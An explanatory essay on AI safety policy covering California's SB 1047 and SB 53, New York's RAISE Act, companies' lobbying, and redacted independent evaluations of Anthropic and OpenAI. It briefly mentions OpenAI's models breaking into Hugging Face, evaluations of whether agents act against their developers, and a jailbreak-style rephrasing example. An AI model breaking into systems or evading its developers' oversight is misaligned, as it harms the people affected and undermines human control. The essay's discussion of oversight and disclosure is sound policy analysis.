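OpenAI's letter opposing California's AI safety bill did not mention trade secrets, privacy law or customers' misuse of models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety rules. It gave no reason why the tests or the shutdown requirement were wrong in themselves.

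The point about expertise is good, since few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But California could have required the tests and asked federal experts to interpret the results. OpenAI's argument also depended on Congress passing a law with comparable duties. The three federal bills it said it supported would have backed a government testing institute, widened access to research resources and trained workers. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to run any tests.

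The warning about engineers leaving was weaker because SB 1047 also applied to companies based outside California. A developer that moved to Texas would have escaped the bill only if it also stopped serving Californians.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he wrote that California had a role in regulating risks to national security, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a high-risk setting. That objection is much closer to what Google and Microsoft had told the EU. Newsom had received a copy of OpenAI's letter, and several members of Congress from California had encouraged him to veto the bill. Either may have influenced him, though he gave a different reason.

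### What survived in SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they must publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or sooner if somebody is in imminent danger. The law does not require them to pass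 a test before release or include a way to shut a model down.

Developers may redact these published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

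Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the full safety documents and the public sees at most a summary. In California, developers publish the documents but decide what to black out. The public therefore gets more by default in California, but the EU's regulator can more easily notice that a developer has hidden something important.

In August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). Developers had spent a year arguing over how demanding the Code should be, and OpenAI was now citing it as a reason for California not to add requirements of its own.

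Lehane proposed that signing the EU's Code should be enough to satisfy California's rules. This would have saved some paperwork, because a developer can use much of the same risk assessment for both. But if a company signed the Code and then ignored it, California would have had to wait for the EU to act. A federal testing agreement is an even poorer substitute, because a company can let an agency test its model for weapons risks without publishing anything.

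OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. SB 53 lets California accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own if they are at least as strict. The law has no such provision for the EU's Code.

Lehane also wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if their American competitors had to follow inconsistent ones. He compared this to burdening California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. A state law may well be hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the United States. But the size of the disadvantage depends on what the law requires, and Lehane gave no estimate. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little compared with training a model, while having to delay a release for six months would be a greater disadvantage.

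New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in SB 53.

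### What companies told the White House

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and received more than 10,000 replies. Google repeated nearly all the arguments it had made in Brussels. It again argued that developers should not be responsible for how others misuse a model. It asked for privacy laws to exempt publicly available information so that they would not obstruct AI development. It also opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections.

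Google and OpenAI both asked for US federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI suggested that developers could work voluntarily with the federal government in return. It also presented access to copyrighted training material as part of the competition with China. Anthropic instead asked the government to tighten export controls on advanced chips and build up its ability to test models for national security risks.

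The plan, published in July 2025, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend certain funds. Companies had asked for more: they wanted the federal government to override state rules. The same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration had promised to remove barriers to AI before it asked for comments, so the replies probably did little to change the plan's general direction.

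A single national law would spare companies from dealing with 50 different sets of definitions and deadlines. But California and New York ended up with similar laws, so a company can reuse most of its work on one to comply with the other. Asking for a national law also leaves open how strict it should be. If states have to stop regulating before Congress agrees on a law, companies will have no rules to follow in the meantime.

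### Danger as a reason for secrecy

In the EU, Bitkom warned that attackers could look for weaknesses in leaked source code, but companies mostly defended secrecy as a way to protect their investment. Developers of frontier models now also argue that publishing some safety information would be dangerous. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors" and that other information was commercially sensitive.

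The argument about danger is stronger than one about trade secrets, because a published detail that helps someone carry out an attack would harm the public. But it justifies withholding less than companies may want. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, but answers 5% of the time if the user phrases the request as a chemistry exam. Publishing the exact wording would help attackers until the developer fixes the fault. The 5% figure would help them much less, and customers and legislators need it.

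Developers' answer to this problem is to let outsiders see the information in confidence. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The published terms differ:

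| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six weeks with selected models, tests and transcripts | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff |
| What the company can remove from reports | Anything in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | It can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | It can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
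| Another important term | Anthropic cannot veto findings | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Information from talks with employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

The terms for METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) all allow the evaluators to tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms for METR, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

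OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal because, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, the models a company is still testing may be the ones outsiders most need to know about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, but that committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

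Critics also say that OpenAI has not kept its chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

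*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers commonly give software companies such a period because a published flaw is most dangerous before it is fixed. The period needs a fixed end, or a company could delay an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

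### What Anthropic removed

The first large test of these redaction rules was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

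Redactions had caused fewer problems in an earlier exercise. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's competitors are much more interested in its research speed, which may explain why Anthropic removed so much more information about it.

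In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two and a higher true figure was considered "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. At that rate, a year's work takes about 6.1 months, compared with 6 months at a factor of two. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

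A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

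Anthropic's commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate. If the removed passages describe a method that speeds up research, Anthropic would lose its lead by publishing them, and its competitors would move faster, which it considers dangerous. Either concern alone would have been enough reason to remove the same passages.

Byrne's request helps test both reasons, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. Showing it the report would help competitors only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk, since the committee's members are politicians, while METR's staff work on Anthropic's equipment in Anthropic's offices. But Anthropic could let the members, or an adviser they trust, read the report there too, much as an authority could inspect source code on a provider's premises. The important difference is that the AI Act obliges providers to cooperate, whereas Anthropic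 chose METR and agreed the terms with it.

### Government access before release

Governments have also obtained access to the models themselves, mostly without a law requiring it. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

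OpenAI had wanted the federal government to take the lead because this would bring "clarity and certainty", but federal involvement brought little certainty. SB 53 lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes the required documents, whereas the federal government had now held back particular models without a published standard for doing so. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This secrecy covers the government's decisions as well as the companies' models, so outsiders cannot check whether the government treats competitors equally.

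Companies can also decline to take part in a voluntary arrangement. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

### Developers that wanted more regulation

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. After legislators made some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But it did not support every bill, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the RAISE Act's fines could hurt smaller companies.

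Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because leading developers already published safety frameworks, and without a law, competition might tempt them to disclose less. This is plausible, and it also means that the law was a small burden for Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to shape regulation for its own benefit. SB 53 is poor evidence for that charge if the supposed victims are start-ups, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

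By late 2026, Anthropic was asking for a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, which could cost it much more. White reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted legislation to include this limit so that people would stay involved in AI development. He argued that development could otherwise become too fast for human oversight. Companies had earlier argued in Brussels that such oversight could make AI too slow.

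A speed limit would restrict Anthropic's own research, so the proposal is better evidence of sincere concern than the company's support for SB 53. The limit could also help Anthropic if the company is ahead when it takes effect, because competitors would find it harder to catch up. To set such a limit, legislators would need to know how fast Anthropic's research is moving and why, and much of the evidence is in the passages the company removed from METR's report.
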